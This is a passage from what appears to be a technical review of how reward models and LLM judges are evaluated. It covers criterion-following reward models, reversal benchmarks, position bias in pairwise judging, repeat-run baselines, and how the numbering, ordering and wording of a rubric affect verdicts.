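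This training had limits when the criterion was unusual. Pitis and colleagues told the models to give poor replies higher ratings, and measured agreement with the original labels. Mistral CARM's agreement on Preference Bench fell from 91.3% to 29.3%; a complete reversal would have given about 9%. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, its agreement fell only from 77.2% to 51.8%. GPT-4 Turbo, without the extra training, fell to 39.3% on the same votes.

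The other step, inferring the criterion, was feasible from a few examples. GPT-4 Turbo relabelled the test set as five invented users would, then wrote a profile of each user from a few of that user's choices. Mistral CARM matched 52.8% of the labels with no profile, 76.2% with a profile inferred from 32 choices, and 80.3% with the true profile. No real users took part, so these figures measure agreement with preferences simulated by GPT-4 Turbo.

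The data are still used, but they contain few examples of any single kind of criterion. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) tested on five of the categories, each with more than 80 examples, and left out the others because they had too few.

### RewardAnything and RABench

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) present an 8-billion-parameter reward model of the same name, designed around a stated criterion, which they call a principle. The model reads a principle in plain language, a prompt and a list of replies, then writes out its reasoning, scores each reply and ranks the list. Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style. They trained the model on 150 and kept 50 for testing.

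The model was trained with reinforcement learning. It produced several evaluations of the same list, and training reinforced those that earned a higher reward than the rest of the group. Format accounted for 15% of the reward and agreement with a reference evaluation for 85%. Swapping two replies of very different quality lowered the reward more than swapping two that were nearly equal.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the reference evaluations. An algorithm combined the four models' rankings by keeping the longest order that enough of them supported. The training set had about 4,000 lists, which no person checked. For the test set, RABench, two people reviewed every ranking, and Yu and colleagues kept the 1,002 that both accepted, which contain 31,806 pairs.

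| Model | Accuracy on RABench pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything-8B | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% |
| FsfairX (ordinary reward model) | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B (RewardAnything before training) | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything trained and run without principles | 67.4% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B (ordinary reward model) | 64.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (ordinary reward model) | 63.0% |

RewardAnything scored more than ten points higher than its base model and beat the ordinary reward models by a similar margin or more. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 had an advantage because they were among the four models that helped set the test labels. RewardAnything learned from labels by the same four models, so its score partly measures how well it imitates them.

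A reward model that ignores the principle can also score well above 50% on RABench. Ten language models wrote the replies, all trying to follow the principle. The more capable ones probably wrote better replies under most principles, so a reward model that judged only general quality would often pick the winner. The version of RewardAnything without principles still scored 67.4%, so the principles added about 14 points. RABench would test principle-following more directly if it ranked the same replies under opposed principles.

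### Results from 2026

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) extended the reversal idea to groups of four replies. For each of 1,097 requests, language models wrote four replies in contrasting styles. They then rewrote the request in four ways, each of which suits one reply best. For a request about armed robbery, one version asks for a precise legal definition and another asks for an explanation suited to teenagers at a safety workshop. The criterion is part of the prompt, so an ordinary reward model can respond to it.

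A model that always preferred the same reply would get 50% of the pairs right and pick the best of the four replies 25% of the time. The highest scores among 24 reward models were 69.97% on the pairs and 49.27% on picking the best reply. The two models tested that were trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns preferences without a separate score, got 55.4% and 54.5% of the pairs right, hardly better than a fixed preference. Zhou and Li checked only a fifth of the items by hand, so faulty labels may account for some of the errors.

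A user can also convey a criterion through examples of earlier choices. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, put such examples in a reward model's prompt and then swapped their "chosen" and "rejected" labels. The swap changed 14.05% of the initially correct verdicts. That is very low, although even a perfect model might not change every verdict, because swapped examples don't always determine the opposite verdict on a new prompt.

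Including the examples raised a Qwen model's training accuracy on one dataset from 48.4% to 97.1%, so the models weren't simply ignoring them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suspect that the models picked up shortcuts from the content of the examples, such as which questions a user had asked before, without connecting the labels to the replies.

Their alternative converts each example into a small change in the model's weights:

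ΔW = η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are internal representations of the chosen and rejected replies, v is a direction associated with high reward, and η sets the step size. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels reverses the sign of the weight change, so the labels necessarily affect the weights. The method improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over the best earlier methods.

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, trained a model specifically to learn from examples in the prompt and got much better results from them. When the examples favoured harmful or dishonest replies, the model followed the reversed standard up to 89% of the time. Part of the difference from the 14% could be because those examples all followed one standard, while a real user's past choices may reflect several.

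### Reusing a model on the strength of its benchmark score

A reward model's score on a general benchmark, like a judge's accuracy, is good evidence only for similar texts and for the standard behind the benchmark's labels. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter model, with 95.1% on RewardBench but 44.8%, worse than chance, on the hard part of RM-Bench. Correctness was still the standard there, but each pair set a plain correct answer against a wrong one with more detail and formatting.

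Accuracy also falls when the desired style varies. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scores 92.5% on RewardBench in the same comparison, but Zhou and Li found that it got 64.7% of their pairs right.

A reward model can score well on a test of principles without seeing them. Wang, Zeng and colleagues built PrincipleBench from 487 pairs of replies in which one satisfies a principle, such as clarity or relevance, and the other doesn't. Three people had to agree on every label. A Bradley–Terry model that never saw the principles scored 89.5%, close to the 91.6% scored by a model the same researchers had trained to read them. People generally like clear and relevant replies, so a model that has learned general preferences already tends to favour the right one. If the principles were reversed, the Bradley–Terry model would make the same choices and score about 10%.

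Before reusing a fixed reward model for a new criterion, a developer can label a sample of replies by that criterion and measure how often the model's preferences agree with the labels. A model that accepts a stated criterion also needs to be tested on reversal pairs, because it can score high on PrincipleBench without following the criterion if its learned preferences already agree with it.

Liu and colleagues' CDRRM writes its own rubric for each comparison and then judges by it. Its best version averaged 88.3% on three general benchmarks, against 81.4% for INF-ORM. All three benchmarks have fixed labels, so these results don't show whether CDRRM would follow a user's rubric.

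Scores for models that accept a principle can differ widely between tests. RewardAnything got 81.9% on RABench but 73.5% on PrincipleBench, where models that compare replies had to choose correctly with the replies in both orders. Wang, Zeng and colleagues corrected RewardAnything's reported RM-Bench score from 86.4% to 83.1%, because Yu and colleagues had averaged over examples instead of over subject areas.

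### Reward models in training

A reward model without a criterion can train a model towards a new standard only as far as the reward model's existing preference favours that standard. Three experiments compared such rewards with rewards that depend on a stated or demonstrated criterion.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with a reward model that reads a reply and a principle and answers yes or no to whether the reply satisfies the principle. The reward is log P(yes) − log P(no). On Arena Hard v2, a test of general reply quality, the trained model's score rose from 44.0 to 55.6 with this reward and to 47.5 with a Bradley–Terry reward. The principle-based reward model also reasoned at length before answering, which the Bradley–Terry model couldn't do, so the principles may not account for the whole difference. The test didn't measure whether the trained model had become better at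 following any particular principle.

Yu and colleagues came closer to testing a new criterion. They trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 prompts, using RewardAnything to apply a single principle that the reward model hadn't seen before: refuse harmful requests gently and offer an alternative, but don't refuse safe ones. They report slightly fewer mistaken refusals and more constructive replies to unsafe requests than with an ordinary Skywork reward model. This is encouraging, but it covers only one principle and one pair of trained models. The quality of the resulting text was also judged by GPT-4.1, which had helped label RewardAnything's training data.

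Hong, Tang and Wang conveyed mathematical correctness to their reward model through eight examples of right and wrong solutions, and used its scores to train a small Qwen model. The trained model solved 53.8% of the 500 problems in MATH-500, compared with 51.4% when trained with a Bradley–Terry reward and 50.4% when trained with a program that checked the final answer. Changing one constant in their reward model lowered the 53.8% to 50.2%. With 500 problems, the standard error of each figure is about two percentage points, so the experiment doesn't establish that the examples helped.

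None of the three experiments trained the same model once under a criterion and once under its reverse. That comparison would show directly how much the stated criterion affects training, because general improvements would appear in both runs and any difference between them would come from the criterion.

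## How the order of the candidates affects the verdict

A reward model scores each reply separately, so the order of the replies does not affect its scores. But a judge that compares two texts in one prompt can reach a different verdict depending on which text comes first. Uyar therefore ran every member of a criterion family in both orders and combined the results. He concluded that order effects cause many of the failures on BioRubric, but his figures support only a weaker claim.

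### Combining the two orders

Uyar's judge sees two texts, labelled A and B, and a prompt that ends just before the answer. He doesn't let the judge write a reply. Instead, he reads off the probability that it gives to each letter as the next word. For two texts X and Y, the procedure is:

1. Show X as A and Y as B, and record the log-probability of each letter.
2. Swap the texts and record the log-probabilities again.
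3. Map the letters back to the texts. X is "A" in the first prompt and "B" in the second.
4. Average each text's two log-probabilities. For X, this is S(X) = ½ [log p(A | X first) + log p(B | X second)].
5. Pick the text with the higher S. If the two scores are within 0.000001 of each other, record a tie, which counts as wrong.
6. Record an order disagreement if the two prompts, taken separately, favour different texts.

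The difference S(X) − S(Y) is the average of the log-odds for X over the two orders. Suppose X is the right text, and the log-odds combine a signal m for X with a pull b towards whichever text comes first. The log-odds for X are then m + b when X comes first and m − b when X comes second, and their average is m.

Suppose the judge's bias toward the first text is b = 3 and its preference for the right text is m = 0.5, both in log-odds. The log-odds for the right text are then +3.5 (a 97% chance) when it comes first and −2.5 (an 8% chance) when it comes second. The two verdicts conflict, but the log-odds average +0.5, so the right text wins.

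If the pull from the order of the candidates is additive, the judge's verdict changes with the order whenever the pull is larger than the signal, m, but the averaged verdict depends only on whether m is positive. Disagreement between the two orders therefore shows only that the signal was weak compared with the pull, and can't explain why an averaged verdict is wrong.

The pull toward the first text may not be additive. If the signal favors the right text by 0.5, but the pull is 2 when the right text comes first and 4 when the wrong text does, the log-odds for the right text are +2.5 and −3.5. These average to −0.5, so the wrong text wins. A constant pull of 3 and a signal of −0.5 would produce the same two log-odds, so an evaluator couldn't distinguish the two cases from this pair alone. They would have to check whether the pull stays roughly constant over many items.

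Other ways of combining the results from the two orders lose information. An evaluator who sees only the two verdicts has one vote for each text and usually records a tie, as Zheng and colleagues did. Averaging the probabilities instead of their logarithms gives the right text 52%, so it still wins, but the margin shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.09.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, showed that when two texts are nearly equal in quality, this shrinkage multiplies the margin by 1 − D². Here D = tanh(b/2) is the rate at which the judge picks the first of two equally good texts minus the rate at which it picks the second. For a judge that picks the first 90% of the time, D is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so only 36% of its sensitivity to quality remains visible. Such a judge can seem almost insensitive to quality when it is mainly responding to position.

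Liu and colleagues corrected for this by adding a separate position term for each judge to the Bradley–Terry formula. On MT-Bench, the correction moved GPT-4 ahead of claude-v1 into first place, where it also ranked in the human votes. *DIAL* (2026) traces order effects in the Bradley–Terry model to work by Davidson and Beaver in 1977.

### Order effects on BioRubric

Uyar's two judges contradicted themselves at very different rates under the ordinary prompt:

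| | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Order disagreement, all items | 29.2% | 94.4% |
| Base criterion | 29.3% | 94.5% |
| First rewording | 15.8% | 93.2% |
| Second rewording | 32.7% | 94.5% |
| Counterfactual criterion | 38.8% | 95.8% |
| Share of prompts in which the judge picked the first text | 61.2% | 92.2% |

On QA-Key, where one candidate simply matches the answer key, the rates were only 0.7% and 18.0%.

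Qwen's verdict changed with the order of the candidates most often on the counterfactual items. This would be expected if something besides the criterion favours the base winner, because the counterfactual would then leave a weaker signal for the effect of order to overcome. But the wording of the criterion made about as much difference. Qwen's verdict changed about half as often under the first rewording as under the base criterion, although the two mean the same thing.

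The last row of the table shows the direction of the bias. Qwen picked the first text in 61.2% of prompts and contradicted itself on 29.2% of items. It must therefore have picked whichever text came first in both orders on about 26% of items, and whichever came second on about 3%, so nearly nine in ten of its contradictions favoured the first position.

A judge can also contradict itself without favoring either position overall. Under Uyar's stricter prompt, Qwen picked the first text in 50.6% of prompts but still contradicted itself on about 20% of items. The overall rate was close to even because the contradictions now went in both directions and cancelled out. Under the same prompt, Llama shifted to picking the first text 99.4% of the time. Since each text came first in half the prompts, Llama still picked each one about equally often, and a count of wins per text would have looked balanced.

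### Whether order effects explain the failures

Uyar argues that the largest failures are often mediated by path dependence, where the verdict depends on how equivalent material is laid out in the prompt. Llama's results are the most dramatic but surprisingly poor evidence for this. Its verdicts contradicted each other on 94.5% of the base items, yet its averaged verdict was right on 72.7% of them, so at least two-thirds of the items had both contradictory verdicts and a correct average.

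*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that when a judge picks a different text in each order, it is right in exactly one of them. Ignoring ties, Llama's accuracy in a single order must therefore have averaged between 47% and 53% on the base items. Averaging the log-probabilities over the two orders recovered a signal that single verdicts would have almost completely hidden.

Order disagreement can't explain which of Llama's families failed, either, because 599 of the 600 families contained at least one disagreement. Those 599 include at least 129 of the 130 families in which every averaged verdict was right.

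#### The audit

Uyar audited 50 BioRubric failures for each judge and labelled 34 of Qwen's and 36 of Llama's as order effects. This label took precedence over the one for failing to follow the rubric, so the counts show how often order disagreement accompanied a failure, but not how often it caused one.

The failures also need to be compared with families that passed. Qwen had at least one order disagreement in 416 of its 600 families, or 69%, and the audit gave the order label to 68% of its failures. The comparison is loose, because the label may have required more than one disagreement in a family. But on these numbers, the failures don't look unusually order-dependent. An audit that allowed both labels and also applied them to a sample of successes would be much more informative.

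#### Families with no disagreement

Uyar's better test excludes every family in which the order changed Qwen's picks. The fidelity gap was 0.217 among the remaining 184 families, compared with 0.315 among the 416 excluded and 0.285 across all 600. So Qwen often failed to follow the criterion even where the order did not affect its picks.

The gap consists of 171 families with a correct base verdict and an error elsewhere, 40 of them stable and 131 unstable. If the unstable families had failed at the same rate as the stable ones, about 90 of them would have failed instead of 131. Taken at face value, order instability accounts for the other 41 failures, or roughly a quarter of the gap.

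I would not take it quite at face value, since the comparison has a selection problem.

A family counts as stable only if the signal exceeds the pull in all four of its members, so the stable families are mostly those with strong signals. They would tend to have fewer narrow errors and a smaller gap even if the pull were perfectly additive and never changed an averaged verdict. Selecting stable families can also have the opposite effect, because a judge that strongly favors one text will be stable and still wrong under the counterfactual.

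Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had the same problem when they measured whether judges favour texts from their own model family. Keeping only the pairs with consistent verdicts raised the measured favouritism from 0.067 to 0.211. They did not treat the higher figure as a corrected estimate, because the restriction selects on the outcome and changes the mix of judges.

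Llama's failures on QA-Key are more closely associated with order disagreements. Of its 17 failed families, 15 were among the 306 with an order disagreement and two were among the other 294. This is the best support for Uyar's claim, although weak signals could again cause both the disagreements and the failures.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing the pull toward one slot without changing the texts or the criterion, for instance by renaming the slots from A and B to 1 and 2. If the pull is additive, the disagreement between the two orders may change a lot, but the verdicts averaged over both orders should stay the same.

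### Stronger judges and closer texts

Uyar's judges are small and old, but *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests 13 models, some of them much stronger, with a suite called Sage. Sage has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders. The answers in the easy set come from six models of very different ability, while those in the hard set all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash and so are much closer in quality. The table shows the share of pairs on which the two orders led to inconsistent verdicts.

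| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Human annotators | 14.5% | 33.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, and GPT-5-Chat's rate was far higher. The paper's abstract wrongly gives the figure of nearly a quarter for both Gemini and GPT-5.

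The additive model predicts the rise from the easy set to the hard one, because a smaller difference in quality means a smaller m. But these rates don't measure the pull alone. Sage also counts a pair as inconsistent when the judge declares a tie in one order and a winner in the other. Feng and colleagues ran the judges at their default settings, which leave some randomness in the replies, so part of the inconsistency would have appeared even without swapping the order. They found that two judges' overall scores barely changed over ten runs, but an average over 9,750 pairs can be steady while many individual verdicts change. The human figures are even harder to compare, because different people judged the two orders and their ordinary disagreements count as inconsistency.

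Order still affects the verdict when the judge is given a specific criterion. *FiRE* (2026) had language models compare translations on one quality at a time. For translations from English to Chinese, judges on average kept their verdict when the order was swapped on 65.6% of pairs for faithfulness, 67.4% for fluency and 65.6% for consistency of style.

The position a judge favors can also vary from task to task. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favored the second of two summaries. Its verdict depended on the order for 908 samples, and it picked the second slot in both orders on 794 of these and the first slot in both orders on one. GPT-4o-mini also favored the second slot there, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it gave most of its votes to the first response on 21 of 29 questions. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested a model called JEV on comparisons from political science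 and found a bias towards the second statement in one study and almost none in another. An evaluator therefore can't measure a judge's position bias on one task and use that measurement to correct its verdicts on another.

### Texts that deserve a tie

If two texts are equally good, m is zero, so any preference for one slot must be pull. Usami, Hara and colleagues used this idea in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) to test judges that could declare a tie. They say a judge has "dark current" when it picks a winner between two identical texts. The term comes from the small current that light sensors produce even in the dark.

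Three small and mid-sized models declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical, non-blank texts. That is reassuring about exact copies but not about much else, because a judge can notice that two texts are identical without comparing their quality. The same models behaved very differently on 60 pairs of distinct texts that met the same requirements on a checklist:

| Judge | Same slot in both orders | Same text in both orders | Winner in one order only | Tie in both orders |
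|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (compressed) | 32 | 27 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (compressed) | 5 | 0 | 21 | 34 |

The first two models are Uyar's, or close to them. Llama chose the same slot in both orders almost every time, much as it did on BioRubric. Qwen2.5-14B sometimes chose the same slot and sometimes the same text, which suggests that it has both a position bias and preferences between the texts. Nobody independently confirmed that the texts were equally good, so some of its 27 stable choices may reflect real differences in quality. Choosing the same slot in both orders is a contradiction whether or not the texts are equally good, because it means preferring a different text each time.

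In a later test, Usami and colleagues avoided the uncertainty about equality by having judges compare computer programs. They paired each program with a differently written one and checked every permitted input to confirm that both gave the same output. Three newer models, including gpt-oss-120b, declared a tie on all 96 pairs in both orders, and they still picked the correct program over a faulty one in most cases. The programs came from eight simple templates and the criterion was unambiguous, but the result shows that a judge can avoid choosing by position when two texts are equivalent, at least if the prompt permits a tie, whereas Uyar's judges had to choose A or B.

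### Separating order effects from random variation

A judge may change its verdict after a swap simply because it would have changed it anyway. To find out, the evaluator runs the identical prompt again and measures how often the judge agrees with itself. This is the repeat-run baseline. The order effect is then the extra disagreement that the swap produces:

excess = (agreement between identical runs) − (agreement between the two orders)

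Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, used this subtraction for a different change to the prompt, the numbering of a rubric's score levels. Their results show that the baseline is needed even when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, is set to zero. At that setting, the seven judges reproduced their own scores exactly in only 64% to 98% of cases, depending on the judge and the benchmark.

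In *JEV versus LLMs*, repeating 493 identical comparisons changed the winner in 1.4% of cases. Swapping the order of the statements changed it in 8.8% of cases in one study and 8.5% in the other, so order accounts for about seven percentage points of the disagreement.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured both kinds of change for 17 judges. They report how often a single run matches the majority of three to five repeated runs. Doubling the shortfall from 100% gives the highest rate at which two identical runs could disagree, which is the "repeat" figure here:

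| Judge | MT-Bench: repeat (at most) | MT-Bench: swap | JudgeBench: repeat (at most) | JudgeBench: swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.0% | 18.9% | 2.6% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.2% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.4% | 13.7% | 13.4% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 11.4% | 6.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.2% | 3.5% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

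Qwen 3 8B almost always gives the same verdict when a prompt is repeated, so nearly all of its changes are order effects. A test that only repeated the prompt would have rated it the most dependable of the six judges on MT-Bench. GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict after a swap more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash did on MT-Bench, but most of its changes could be random. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict after a swap no more often than random variation could explain. The comparison is rough, because each repeat in this study covered both orders, and Norman and colleagues switched reasoning off or kept it to a minimum where they could. Still, it suggests that the best judges of early 2026 had little order effect left on these two benchmarks, though their pairs may be easier to separate than those in Sage's hard set.

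A very high rate of disagreement between the two orders can rule out random variation as the only cause, even if no comparison is repeated in the same order. If a judge picks one text with probability p whatever the order, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. The probability is q² + (1 − q)², or at least 50%, for a judge that ignores the texts and picks the first slot with probability q. Awuni and colleagues used this to interpret results from four open model families. Gemma's verdicts reversed on 78.8% of pairs, which is too many for random variation alone and about the rate expected from a judge that picks the first slot 88% of the time. Llama's and Qwen's verdicts reversed on 47.3% and 42.1% of pairs. Those rates are too low for a judge that ignores the texts, but they could come from random variation or a weaker bias towards one position.

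By the same argument, random variation can't explain the 94.4% disagreement of Uyar's Llama judge. The argument doesn't rule it out for Qwen, whose 29.2% is below the limit, and Uyar didn't report how often Qwen's verdict changed when the same prompt was rerun. But he read the probabilities directly instead of sampling replies, so a rerun should give almost the same numbers. Random variation would also have favoured the two slots about equally, whereas Qwen's contradictions favoured the first slot by roughly eight to one.

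## How the wording and numbering of a rubric affect the verdict

Like the order of the candidates, a rubric's wording, the numbers for its score levels, and the order of its items shouldn't affect the verdict if the standard stays the same. To test a judge, an evaluator changes one of these rubric features without changing the meaning, then counts how many more verdicts change than in a repeat run with the original rubric. Bagaria and colleagues ran the opposite test, in which they changed the meaning and the verdicts should have changed too.

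Renumbering and reordering a rubric are the cleanest changes because they leave every description intact. Rewording it requires someone to establish that the two versions mean the same thing.

### Reversing the score scale

Five-point rubrics usually attach 5 to "excellent" and 1 to "very poor". Kim and colleagues reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent, and left the criteria unchanged. They then converted the reversed scores back to the ordinary scale:

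converted score = lowest score + highest score − reversed score

A score on a reversed five-point scale, where 1 is best, converts to the ordinary scale when subtracted from 6. A judge that gives a summary 4 on the ordinary scale should therefore give it 2 on the reversed one. If it gives 4 both times, it has rated the same summary good and then poor.

The deficit is the repeat-run agreement minus the agreement between an ordinary run and a converted reversed run. Kim and colleagues measured it for seven judges on five benchmarks. These are some of the results on SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings:

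| Judge | Reversal agreement | Repeat agreement | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 0.819 | 0.862 | 0.042 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.808 | 0.977 | 0.169 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.779 | 0.806 | 0.027 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.705 | 0.782 | 0.077 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.652 | 0.901 | 0.249 |

Gemma-4-31B and gpt-5.4 have almost the same agreement under reversal, but they differ in how often they reproduce their scores when nothing changes. Gemma reproduces 97.7%, so the reversal lowers its agreement by 17 percentage points. gpt-5.4 reproduces only 86.2%, so most of its disagreement would have occurred without the reversal. Gemma ranks second of the seven judges on raw agreement under reversal and sixth on the deficit, which is the drop from its agreement when nothing changes.

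The deficit was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and zero for gpt-5.4 on JudgeBench. In 30 combinations it exceeded 0.02, the margin Kim and colleagues allow for ordinary noise. In 25 of those, the 95% interval was also above zero. Larger models didn't reliably have smaller deficits. Qwen3.5-122B had a bigger deficit than Qwen3.5-27B on four of the five benchmarks.

Judges may do worse on a reversed scale because they apply an unfamiliar scale less consistently. Kim and colleagues checked this for gpt-4o-mini on part of SummEval. Two reversed runs agreed on 86.6% of scores and two ordinary runs on 90.2%, but an ordinary and a reversed run agreed on only 65.0%. Inconsistency therefore explains little of that judge's deficit. The judge may be biased towards certain numbers, or it may sometimes apply the ordinary scale by mistake.

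The test also cannot detect a judge that gives every text a 3, the middle of the scale. A 3 converts to 3, so that judge's deficit would be zero.

The deficit shows that the number attached to a description can influence the score. It doesn't measure how many ordinary scores are wrong, because few evaluators would choose a scale on which 1 is best. For six of the seven judges, the deficit on SummEval was smallest for consistency, which a judge can check against the source document, and largest for coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges are steadier when they can check a criterion against something outside the response. The evidence is mixed, because the seventh judge, gpt-5.4, had its largest deficit on consistency.

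#### Averaging the two directions

Kim and colleagues also averaged each ordinary score with its converted reversed score. Compared with a single ordinary run, this raised the correlation with human ratings in 13 of 14 settings, and accuracy on pairwise benchmarks in 17 of 21. But averaging two runs reduces random error even when both use the same scale. It also allows half-point values, which break ties between candidates.

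The comparison is fairer if every method gets two runs. Kim and colleagues tested four open models on five benchmarks, comparing the mixed average (one ordinary run and one reversed run) with the average of two ordinary runs and the average of two reversed runs. The mixed average did not clearly beat both alternatives in any of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. On RewardBench, for example, it improved Gemma's accuracy by 2.84 points over two ordinary runs but by only 0.19 over two reversed runs, so most of the gain seems to have come from using the reversed scale rather than from mixing the two scales.

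As with the order of the candidates, averaging cancels only a bias that is equal and opposite in the two runs, such as a constant lean towards high numbers. A judge that is too generous overrates texts whichever way the scale runs, so the average is just as generous. Averaging is therefore a reasonable way to avoid depending on one direction of the scale, but Kim and colleagues' results don't show that it improves accuracy more than an ordinary second run would.

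### The order of score levels and criteria

A judge's verdict can also depend on where a score level appears in the list, even when each level keeps its number and description. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six open models. For a five-point rubric, the test used ten orders in which every level appears twice in each position. A judge that picks "good" wherever it appears will therefore pick each position in two of the ten runs.

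On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, picking it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Telling the judge to ignore the order made almost no difference.

Averaging over several orders improved the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 settings, compared with the same number of runs in one fixed order. The improvement was mainly in the judges with the strongest bias. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones, and three orders gave about 70% of the gain.

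The order of the criteria matters too when a judge scores several in one reply. Xu and colleagues moved each criterion through every position in the prompt and tested whether its position affected its scores. Across six judges and ten criteria, 58 of the 60 tests were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about three. The largest shift was 0.80 points on a five-point scale, for Qwen3.5-9B on SummEval. For each judge and dataset, the gap between a criterion's best and worst positions averaged between 0.21 and 0.53 points. A shift of that size could matter if, for example, a developer accepts only texts that score at least 4 on safety.

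Xu and colleagues also examined how the order of the score levels affects which of four candidate replies wins. The top candidate under one fixed order differed from the one under the balanced average on 15% to 41% of prompts. Position bias does not explain all of these differences, since GPT-OSS-120B had almost no position bias but still changed its top choice on 21% to 38% of prompts. Some of the changes may be ties that the average resolved, because a fixed order mostly produces whole-number scores, which often tie, while averages over ten orders rarely do.

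### Items judged together

HealthBench rubrics average about 11 items per conversation. A judge can grade each item in a separate call or the whole list in one call, which is cheaper. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that the two methods often give different results, an effect it calls rubric interference. The results should be the same, because whether a reply mentions a drug's side effects doesn't depend on what else the rubric asks for.

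It measures interference with four changes to the list, while the conversation and the item of interest stay fixed:

- Expansion compares the verdict on an item judged alone with the verdict on it in the full list.
- Subsetting compares a shorter list with a longer one that contains it.
- Reordering shuffles the list.
- Noise injection adds items from unrelated conversations.

In the expansion test on HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on every item for only 36% of replies. This figure exaggerates the inconsistency, because a reply fails if even one verdict changes. The judge kept its verdict on 88.7% of individual items, and if the changes were independent, a reply with nine items would keep all its verdicts about 34% of the time. Noise alone doesn't explain the changes, since all the models tested had a self-agreement of at least 0.98 across repeated runs. That leaves about nine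 percentage points for the effect of judging the items together.

Interference also grew as the list got longer. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with graded items, the average difference between Qwen3-32B's separate and joint scores rose from 0.20 points with two items to 0.36 with eight. In one example, Qwen3-14B gave an answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factuality when it judged them separately. When it judged three items at once, comprehension rose to 4 and factuality fell to 2. The total hardly changed, so an evaluator who looked only at it could easily have missed these shifts.

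It is less clear whether judges are more accurate when they assess rubric items separately or together. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* uses separate verdicts as the standard for training judges, but acknowledges that related items may sometimes provide useful context. Its comparison with GPT-4.1 on HealthBench gave mixed results. Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 72.9% of items when it judged them separately and 77.3% when it judged them together, while Qwen3-32B's agreement fell from 83.0% to 81.5%. GPT-4.1 is only another judge, so agreement with it doesn't show which verdicts are correct, but these figures give little reason to assume that separate verdicts are more accurate.

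### Rewording a criterion

In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) tested rewordings with newer judges and more realistic criteria than Uyar's. They wrote 12 criteria for emotional-support conversations, each in four forms, in Korean and English. The negated form meant the same as the affirmative one, and the form with an exception meant the same as the one with a condition. Six low-cost judges gave different verdicts on equivalent forms in 11% to 15% of cases, about as often as Uyar's Qwen judge failed a rewording on BioRubric.

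The models differed widely in how often they changed their verdicts. On short constructed dialogues with Korean rubrics, Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed 3.8% of its verdicts and GPT-5.4 nano changed 24.3%. Han and Kim measured consistency across repeat runs with a kappa coefficient instead of a rate of changed verdicts, so random variation can't be subtracted directly from these percentages. But GPT-5.4 nano was also the least consistent across repeat runs, so some of its changes are probably random.

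One of their examples shows how a rewording can cause an error. The criterion required the counsellor to end with a summary, and the negated Korean version said that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised, but it applied the rule backwards and returned "violated".

If two items are equivalent, a judge that gives them different verdicts must be wrong about at least one. So if the verdict changes in 14% of equivalent pairs, at least 7% of the judge's verdicts across all the pairs are wrong. The evaluator can calculate this minimum without human labels. The true error rate may be higher, because the judge can also give both items the same wrong verdict.

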